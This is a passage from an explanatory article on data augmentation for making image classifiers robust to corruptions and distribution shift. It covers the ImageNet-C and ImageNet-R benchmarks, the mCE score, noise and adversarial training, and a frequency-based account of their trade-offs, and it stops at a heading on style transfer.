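# Data augmentation for robustness to image corruptions and distribution shift

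## The problem, the benchmarks and the rule against training on test corruptions

Data augmentation means altering a machine-learning model's training pictures while keeping their labels, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Mild forms are old and routine, such as mirroring a photograph left to right to get a second training picture. Around 2018, researchers began using stronger forms to train image-recognition models that would keep working when a picture was grainy, out of focus, taken in fog, or not a photograph at all. They added noise to the training pictures, repainted them in the style of artworks, chained simple edits together, or ran them through deliberately damaged neural networks.

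An image classifier that labels about three in four clean photographs correctly can get most of them wrong when they are degraded. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added noise, blur, weather effects and compression to the field's standard test photographs and ran existing models on the results. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues reported in *AugMix* (2019) that this raised error from 22% to 64%. For the network that most later studies used, the error calculated from the original tables is roughly 61% on degraded photographs, compared with 23.9% on clean ones.

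### Classifiers, training and shift

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers build one by training a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, on a large collection of labelled pictures called the training set. After each batch of pictures, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right labels more likely. A network can do well on its training pictures simply by memorising them, so developers then try it on a test set of pictures not used in training. Its clean error is the share of unaltered test pictures that it misclassifies.

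Most work on robustness uses ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's makers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to label them, and from 2010 ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories. Entrants trained on the published labels and submitted predictions for test images whose labels the organisers withheld. The usual version has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 "validation" images with public labels. When later researchers refer to the ImageNet test set, they generally mean these validation images.

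According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the contest's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the network AlexNet won, and to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's rate of about 5%. These figures count an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Robustness studies count only the best guess, so their error rates are much higher even on clean pictures.

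The 2015 winner came from a family of networks called ResNets. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers could make a network worse, even on its own training pictures. A plain 34-layer network had a test error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. They therefore had each small block of layers compute a correction, $F(x)$, and add it to the block's input, $x$, so that the block outputs $F(x) + x$. If no correction is useful, the block can leave its input unchanged. This change reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became a common test network for augmentation research. Keeping the network fixed makes it more likely that a difference in results comes from the training pictures. Ordinary ResNet training already includes some augmentation, though. He and colleagues used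 random crops, random mirror images and shifted colours, and a "standard" baseline in later papers usually includes at least the crops and mirroring.

A test set drawn from the same source as the training set checks for one kind of novelty only. Distribution shift is the name for any systematic difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as

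$$P(X, Y \mid \text{source}) \neq P(X, Y \mid \text{target}),$$

where $X$ is the picture and $Y$ its label. Their example is a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. Here the pictures change, so $P(X)$ differs, while the relation between picture and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same: a painted chair is still a chair. Both halves of the research depend on that condition. It is what entitles a tester to count a wrong answer on a foggy bus as the model's mistake, and what entitles a trainer to keep the label "bus" after adding the fog.

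### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. A corruption here is a low-level degradation that leaves the content recognisable.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
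| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, local stretching, enlarged small images, compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 degraded copies of the whole set, or 3.75 million images. The designers added random variation where possible, so that no two images have the same fog. A smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, so researchers without much computing power can run the same kind of test.

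A synthetic shift is made by editing existing test images, so every corrupted image has a clean original and a rise in error can only come from the corruption. The drawback is that the shift is somewhat artificial. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) credits ImageNet-C with setting the five-severity pattern that later benchmarks copied, but objects that such benchmarks group their degradations by design convenience and not by how images form. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich tie both brightness and contrast to lighting, yet file brightness under weather and contrast under digital.

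*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is hidden, $P(Y \mid X)$ is no longer the same as for clean images, so some of the error on ImageNet-C is probably impossible for any model to remove.

### The score: mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, the 2012 network, on the same images. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images misclassified under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

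$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better.

ResNet-50's results on two corruptions show how mCE differs from actual error. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of those with altered brightness, while ResNet-50 misclassified about 71% and 32%. Dividing ResNet-50's error rates by AlexNet's gives corruption errors of 80 and 57. If these were the only two corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE would be their average, 68.5, and its actual error would be about 51.5%. Over all 15 corruptions, it has an mCE of 76.7 and an actual error near 61%.

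An mCE of 76.7 means that the model makes, on average over the corruptions, about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of images wrong. The score can therefore exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, has a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%) but an mCE of 104.4, largely because its corruption error on JPEG compression is 134. Because each corruption's error is divided by AlexNet's, removing one percentage point of error under brightness lowers that corruption's score by about 1.8 points, but the same improvement under Gaussian noise lowers its score by only 1.1.

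A model may have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first and so compares how much accuracy the networks lose under corruption. ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on mCE but does slightly worse on the relative version, scoring 105.0 over all 15 corruptions. Under JPEG compression, for example, ResNet-50 loses about 23 percentage points and AlexNet about 17. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely improved between 2012 and 2015, and that "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman". The relative score somewhat penalizes accurate models, since they have more accuracy to lose, but the results still don't seem to show much progress.

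Scores from different papers are not always comparable. The standard ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% in both *AugMix* and the original benchmark paper, but its mCE is 80.6 in *AugMix* and 76.7 in the benchmark paper. That difference is as large as some published improvements, so a gain is most informative when measured against the baseline in the same paper.

### ImageNet-R

A model that handles every kind of noise and blur might still fail on a cartoon. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R to test for this. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, where a rendition is any depiction other than an ordinary photograph of the object, such as a painting, an embroidery, a toy or a tattoo. This is a natural shift, meaning that the images are unedited and differ from the training images because of how they were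 collected.

Renditions can serve as a test because networks trained on ImageNet have seen few of them. ImageNet's annotators were told to take "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." To build ImageNet-R, researchers searched Flickr for class names combined with words like "origami", "graffiti" or "plush object", and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers picked out the pictures that showed the named class. Graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The researchers also added an existing set of line drawings, after removing mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class.

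ImageNet-R was limited to 200 classes partly because some objects appear in art less often than others, as radiators do compared with strawberries. The other reason was fairness, since few people could tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, and errors are clearer with coarser classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Unlike the pairs in ImageNet-C, however, the two sets contain different objects in different settings, so the gap has no single cause. Both benchmarks remain in use, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of models that keep adjusting themselves after deployment, lists them among its standard tests.

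### From adversarial examples to wider shifts

Before ImageNet-C, "robustness" in image recognition mostly meant resistance to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error, often by amounts too small to see. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two aims side by side. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its label $y$, they are

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big].$$

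The left-hand expression is accuracy under the worst change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$, chosen for that particular model. The right-hand expression is average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions chosen independently of the model.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the field had settled on the worst-case problem without good reason. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and could not find a convincing real attack in which the change had to be imperceptible. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The mathematical limit on the size of a change also poorly reflects what people notice, since sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change. They tested the leading defence for handwritten digits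 against a crude attack that altered only background pixels, and the defence failed every time.

The relationship between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness is less settled. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Gilmer et al. (2019) gave evidence that errors on adversarial images and on randomly noisy images come from the same underlying weakness. If so, progress on one should bring progress on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found some support for this, because a defence that attackers had already broken still made predictions more stable under ordinary small disturbances. But in the ImageNet-R experiments, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 68.6% and more than tripled its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

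People concerned with AI safety also cared about robustness because a system that fails while appearing confident gives its operators no cue to step in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, funded the ImageNet-C work. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed robustness as one of four open problems, along with monitoring, alignment and the protection of AI systems from wider hazards such as cyberattacks. They asked researchers to look beyond small perturbations to rare and extreme events, and suggested new augmentation techniques as one way to expose models to situations that are hard to photograph.

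### The rule

All of this assumes that the test contains something new to the model. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are short programs that anyone can download and use to generate endless training pictures with the same fog and noise. A model trained on those pictures would score well, but the score would show only that it had learned those 15 corruptions. The benchmark is useful as a sample of the many ways a picture can be corrupted, and it stops being a fair sample once the model has trained on its corruptions. Gilmer and colleagues had already suggested scoring models on transformations held out of training, after noting that networks trained on distorted-text puzzles could read them better than people can.

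Hendrycks and Dietterich told researchers not to train networks on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they did. They allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with the usual crops and mirror images. For tuning a method, they supplied four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They could cite earlier experiments in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not learn to handle others. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a training method, still follows the convention, reporting mCE and using all its benchmark sets only for testing.

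The rule takes some care to follow. For *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues took an existing list of image edits and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and the blanking-out of patches, because these might overlap with the test corruptions. They also wanted to compare their method with one that adds patches of Gaussian noise to the training images. Because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, they used uniform noise instead, in which every shift of a pixel's value within a range is equally likely. This literally complied with the rule, but it cut the corruption error by 12 points on each of the three noise corruptions and left the error for fog unchanged. Patterns like this later led critics to argue that banning only exact copies of the test corruptions was too weak.

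## Training with noise and blur

The most direct way to prepare a classifier for corrupted images is to include them in its training set. Early experiments found that this works very well for the types of corruption used in training. Later work found that whether it also helps with other types depends on details such as the strength of the noise and how many clean images are kept in the training set.

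### Early experiments with blur and other distortions

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) for three more passes through the data with some or all of the pictures blurred. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and the shape of the neighbourhood determines the kind of blur. A disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, a short straight line a moving subject, and a random curved path a shaking camera. The table shows how often the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

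| Test pictures | No blur in training | Sharp + strong defocus | Strong defocus only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Straight-line motion | 83.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

This study had mixed results on whether training on one type of blur carries over to others, though Hendrycks and Dietterich cited it as evidence that it does not. Training on camera shake helped a great deal with defocus, and training on defocus helped somewhat with camera shake. The exception was straight-line motion, where defocus training lowered accuracy by almost three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues thought this was because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while straight-line motion removes it in only one. Leaving sharp pictures out of training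 did far more harm. The network fine-tuned only on strong defocus did slightly better on that blur but became nearly useless on sharp photographs.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found much less carry-over. They tested people and networks on twelve distortions, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. To make the comparison fair, they reduced ImageNet to 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, since people do not normally name a dog's exact breed. Each participant saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a burst of patterned noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on a category. Most experiments had five or six participants, and the full set produced 82,880 answers.

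Three standard networks did about as well as people on minor colour changes. They were slightly worse on low contrast and much worse on uniform noise, blur and rotation. Their mistakes were also less evenly spread. For example, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time under strong uniform noise.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each network beat the human participants by a wide margin on its own distortion, so the network design could handle them. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two further networks learned to handle eight distortions each, but scored only 11% to 14% on the type of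 noise left out of their training, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise alone.

A similar experiment on small images had very different results. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested them on the one left out. When they left out impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy on it was 90%, compared with 54% for ordinary training. The training set still contained shot and speckle noise, which probably helped. When they left out fog, which none of the other corruptions closely resembles, accuracy rose by less than one point over ordinary training.

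The strength of the noise also differed. Geirhos and colleagues replaced up to 95% of pixels in their salt-and-pepper images, and added uniform noise to greyscale images after reducing their contrast to 30%. A network that fails to generalize between such extreme conditions might still generalize between milder ones.

### Noise in patches

Gaussian noise is the usual starting point for milder training. It adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, $\sigma$, sets the strength of the noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives visible grain and $\sigma = 0.5$ gives very heavy grain.

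In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that adding Gaussian noise to whole CIFAR-10 pictures made a network more robust to noise but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, raised clean accuracy but did little for robustness. Their method, Patch Gaussian, combines the two. For each training picture, a program picks a random point as the centre of a square and a noise strength between zero and a maximum. It then adds Gaussian noise to the pixels inside the square, leaving the rest of the picture clean. On ImageNet, the program also picks the size of the square at random, up to slightly more than the whole picture.

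On CIFAR-10, the same network reached a clean accuracy of 96.6% and was more robust than with whole-image noise. The ImageNet results, as mCE (lower is better), were more modest:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE, all 15 corruptions | mCE, 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4% | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, whole-image Gaussian | 75.6% | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
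| ResNet-200, standard | 78.6% | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian | 78.7% | 60.4 | 63.4 |

The 15 test corruptions include Gaussian noise and two similar types, shot and impulse noise, so the scores over all 15 partly measure performance on noise like that used in training. The last column leaves out all three. Patch Gaussian still improves those scores, but by less. Despite the paper's title, ResNet-50 lost a little clean accuracy, though ResNet-200, which has four times as many layers, did not.

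ImageNet-C's published images are JPEG files, so every picture has some compression damage on top of its listed corruption, which also affects these numbers. Lopes and colleagues therefore also applied 12 of the corruptions directly, without saving the results as JPEGs, and scored each network relative to the standard ResNet-50. On this version, Patch Gaussian lowered the ResNet-50's score by 13% overall but by only 3% outside the noise corruptions, so most of its benefit was for noise. They had also chosen the patch size and noise strength by testing on Gaussian noise, which is part of the benchmark, although they argued that this avoided tuning the method to the benchmark.

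### Tuned noise and learned noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, showed that plain noise over the whole picture could do much better than this. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the pictures in each batch. They also searched over noise strengths and found that about $\sigma = 0.5$ worked best. This is stronger than any of the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, whose five levels run from 0.08 to 0.38.

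They repeated the experiment with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel value by $1 + x$ for a random $x$, so bright areas get more noise than dark ones. Speckle is one of the four tuning corruptions, so the model does not train on an exact copy of a test corruption.

Even networks trained on noise keep many weak spots. Gilmer et al. calculated how often random Gaussian noise would fool such networks on each CIFAR-10 test image, and found many errors around most of the images, not just around a few hard ones. Rusak and colleagues' other method, Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), looks for these weak spots automatically. It trains the classifier together with a second, much smaller network that learns which noise hurts the classifier most:

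1. The small network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise. It treats each pixel separately, so it can choose how common small and large changes are but cannot draw patterns. It starts out producing Gaussian noise.
2. A program scales the noise to a fixed total size and adds it to training pictures.
3. The training procedure adjusts the generator so that the classifier makes larger errors.
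4. It then adjusts the classifier to make smaller ones. Half of the pictures in each batch are clean, 30% have the generator's current noise, and 20% have noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier does not forget them.
5. About three times in each pass through the data, a new generator replaces the old one, in case the old one has got stuck on one kind of noise.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the classifier's adjustable numbers, $\phi$ for the generator's, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, ANT solves

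$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big] \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise and $\epsilon$ is its fixed size. The generator found noise that was more harmful than Gaussian noise. A standard ResNet-50 typically failed once Gaussian noise reached a size of 39, but learned noise made it fail at 16. The threshold for learned noise rose to 32 after training with Gaussian noise and to 95 after ANT.

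In a variant, ANT 3×3, the generator processes blocks of 3×3 pixels, so its noise can form small clumps. A network trained this way had 39% accuracy on images corrupted with snow, compared with 36% for ordinary ANT and 33% for the standard network, perhaps because the clumps look a little like snowflakes.

| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, all 15 corruptions | Accuracy, 12 without noise | mCE, all 15 |
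|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% | 77 |
| Speckle noise | 46.4% | about 44.6% | 68 |
| Gaussian noise, the five test strengths | 49.2% | 45.2% | 65 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 49.4% | 47.1% | 64 |
| ANT | 51.1% | 47.7% | 62 |
| ANT 3×3 | 50.4% | 47.0% | 63 |
| AugMix (mixed simple edits) | 48.3% | 50.4% | 65 |

Rusak and colleagues put brackets around the full ImageNet-C scores for Gaussian training and ordinary ANT to warn that the training noise overlapped with the test. They left the brackets off ANT 3×3 because they considered its clumped noise different enough. This exemption is hard to defend, because ANT 3×3 scored 64% to 65% on the three noise corruptions, close to ordinary ANT's 64% to 66% and far above the standard network's 24% to 29%. Speckle training also roughly doubled accuracy on all three. It seems safest to treat the first and last columns as overlapping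 with the training noise for every method except standard training and AugMix.

The middle column is more informative and shows that noise training also improved accuracy on corruptions other than noise. Gaussian training at $\sigma = 0.5$ raised accuracy from 27% to 38% on frosted-glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation, and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. Training on the exact noise strengths in the test gave higher accuracy on noise and lower accuracy elsewhere, as expected of a network fitted to the test. Excluding noise also changes the ranking, from ANT leading AugMix by almost three points to AugMix leading by almost three. Leaving out three corruptions is still only a rough check, and later researchers built sets of deliberately dissimilar corruptions to test both Patch Gaussian and ANT.

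Rusak et al. gave several reasons why they succeeded where others had not. Geirhos et al. had used far stronger distortions, and Gilmer et al. had added noise of random strength to every image and trained from scratch. When Rusak et al. trained from scratch, they got worse results than from fine-tuning.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain mathematically why the share of clean pictures matters. Because a picture has many pixel values, the random changes to them average out, and the total size of the noise is almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. A network that trains only on noisy pictures at a fixed $\sigma$ therefore sees noise of practically one size, and nothing in its training makes it do well on pictures with less noise. In their tests, such a network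 did best at close to the noise strength it had trained on, and worse when the noise was weaker or stronger.

Adding noise to only half of each batch largely solved this. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 46.7%, slightly below standard training, to 55.2% on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. These scores include the noise corruptions. On the 100 classes, the half-noisy mix lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. Vasiljevic and colleagues had seen the same problem with blur, where a network trained only on blurred images could no longer recognize sharp ones.

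Researchers are still adjusting how they combine noise with clean training. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) adds noise only periodically. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, a period of 5 gave the best clean accuracy. A period of 10 also worked well against Gaussian noise but was worse against impulse noise, so robustness to one type of noise still does not ensure robustness to another. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that NoisyMix is the leading method for small images on the public ranking RobustBench. NoisyMix blends pairs of training examples, adds noise to both the images and the network's internal signals, and combines this with AugMix.

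### Why noise training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others

Training with Gaussian noise makes a network more robust to noise and several kinds of blur, but can make it much less robust to fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues explained this difference by breaking images down into spatial frequencies.

Any picture is the sum of striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly like a wave. Patterns with a few broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field. Patterns with many fine stripes have a high frequency and carry sharp edges, texture and grain. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern a picture contains.

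Networks can use both coarse structure and fine detail to classify images. Yin and colleagues removed so much fine detail from ImageNet pictures that only blobs of colour remained, and a network trained on them classified more than 30% correctly. A network trained only on fine detail, in pictures where people could see almost nothing, classified about 50% correctly.

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they added one striped pattern at a time:

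$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

The network was tested on pictures of the form $X + rvU_{i,j}$, where $X$ is a test picture and $U_{i,j}$ is a striped pattern whose frequency and direction depend on $i$ and $j$. The number $v$ sets the pattern's strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, which decides whether a given stripe is light or dark. The network's error rate was measured over many pictures for each pattern. A heat map shows these error rates, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

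The map for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network showed high error almost everywhere except the centre, so nearly any added stripe pattern caused many errors unless the stripes were very broad. Training with Gaussian noise made error much lower at high frequencies and somewhat higher at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues added strong noise made up only of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

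Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. The noise therefore obscures fine detail long before it obscures the broad layout, and a network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely on the layout. This protects it against noise, and also against many blurs, because blur removes detail that the network no longer uses. But fog and low contrast mostly change the broad layout, and a network that depends on it has fewer other features to use.

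Yin and colleagues checked this explanation using a filter instead of noise. They put the filter in front of a network to remove either the high or the low frequencies, and compared the results with noise training. The figures are accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet corruptions, without the extra JPEG compression.

| Corruption | Standard | Gaussian noise training | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
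|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Removing high frequencies changed accuracy in the same direction as noise training on all five corruptions, and removing low frequencies had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that a shift towards low frequencies causes the trade-off. The shift does not explain all of the benefit, since noise training did far better than the filter on noise. Noise training also does not help with every blur. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy on frosted-glass blur from 57% to 80% but lowered accuracy on motion blur from 81% to 77%.

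The same CIFAR-10 experiment shows how much the choice of score can matter. Noise training raised average accuracy from 77% to 83% but improved mCE only from 100 to 98. The mCE used here compares errors with those of the same network under standard training. The standard-trained network misclassified only 10% of foggy images and the noise-trained one misclassified 28%, so fog alone cancelled out much of the gain on other corruptions.

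How much accuracy falls on fog and contrast also depends on how the noise is used. When Yin and colleagues added noise to every training picture, ResNet-50 lost about nine points on each. When Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, the loss was two points on fog and zero on contrast. With Patch Gaussian, ResNet-50 improved slightly on both. Lopes and colleagues found that their Patch Gaussian network still picked up fine detail in its early layers and, unlike one trained on whole-image noise, could recognise pictures from high frequencies alone about as well as a standard network. Keeping some clean detail in training seems to prevent most of the harm.

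However, training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not always improve robustness to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. They suggested that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not the broad layout, which it needs to recognise most objects. Fog also has structure that random noise lacks, even when their frequencies match.

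The later study *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that relying on low frequencies is enough to resist noise. It tested a method for training a small ResNet to focus on low-frequency content. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by only 0.3 points, clean accuracy fell by 0.6, and accuracy on impulse noise fell from 53% to 46%. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so a correction that suits one network may not suit another. The paper proposed measuring each model's sensitivity and changing it by adding a penalty during training.

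Yin and colleagues suggested using more varied augmentation. They tested AutoAugment, a set of image edits chosen by an automatic search to improve clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast edits. It reached an average accuracy of 86% on CIFAR-10-C and an mCE of 64, and did worse than standard training on only one corruption, pixelation. Other researchers have since varied the images' frequencies directly, and *Suppress and Diversify* lists frequency-domain mixing among the main extensions of AugMix.

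### Adversarial training as worst-case noise

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, is also a form of data augmentation. It adds the most harmful small change to each picture and keeps the label. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

ANT learns one kind of noise for all pictures, but here the program finds a separate change $\delta$ for each picture. A fast way to do this is to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then move the value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. The strength $\varepsilon$ is usually given in steps of the 0-to-255 scale on which computers store brightness, so at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ no value changes by more than four steps.

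In most early tests on ImageNet, adversarial training made corruption robustness worse. In their ImageNet-R experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, which had an mCE of 94.0, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. Rusak and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy over all 15 corruptions was 29%, down from 39%. Accuracy fell most on fog, from 46% to 6%, and on contrast, from 39% to 8%, but it rose on pixelation and JPEG compression. Gaussian noise training produces the same pattern in a much milder form. Yin and colleagues' heat maps for CIFAR-10 showed the same shift in sensitivity from high frequencies to the lowest.

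Kireev and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had tested adversarial training at the wrong strength. Those researchers had used existing networks trained to resist an attacker, and a strength that suits that purpose greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training gave 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 73.8% at the usual strength of 8/255 but 82.7% at 1/255, with clean accuracy falling from 95.1% to 93.3%. The network's confidence also matched its accuracy better on corrupted images. A version of the method that limits the total size of the change, instead of the change to each pixel value, reached 83.4% accuracy.

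Training with such tiny changes helped with corruptions more than ten times their size. Kireev and colleagues again explain this by the sizes of noise that training covers. Gaussian training at one strength covers noise of about one size, but adversarial training guards against the worst change of any size up to the limit, so it does not favour one strength in the same way. Performance on fog and contrast still got worse on CIFAR-10-C, as it did with Gaussian noise.

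The benefit almost disappeared on larger images. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-C, weak adversarial training raised accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, or to 48.4% with the version that limits the total size of the perturbation. Adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch gave 55.2%, though the overlap with the test noise helped that score. ANT 3×3 gave 57.7%. Kireev and colleagues tuned the strength of each method on the 15 test corruptions, but tuning on the separate validation corruptions led to the same results. Their experiments show that results from strong adversarial training poorly predict how well weak adversarial training can work, but the large improvement is limited to small images.

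They got somewhat better results by disturbing the network's internal signals as well as the picture, each within its own small limit. This method alone reached 48.8% accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet-C. Adding it to AugMix with its consistency loss, which penalizes different predictions on different versions of one image, raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.3 points.

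## Style transfer and the dispute over shape bias

Style transfer changes a photograph much more than noise or blur does. It repaints the picture in the colours and brushwork of a painting, while the outlines of the objects stay roughly where they were. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, trained networks on repainted photographs and found that they became more robust to many corruptions that were not in their training data. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which include AlexNet and ResNet.) They argued that this was because the networks had learned to recognise objects by shape instead of surface texture. Later experiments confirmed that the training helps, but cast a lot of doubt on the explanation.

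### How style transfer works

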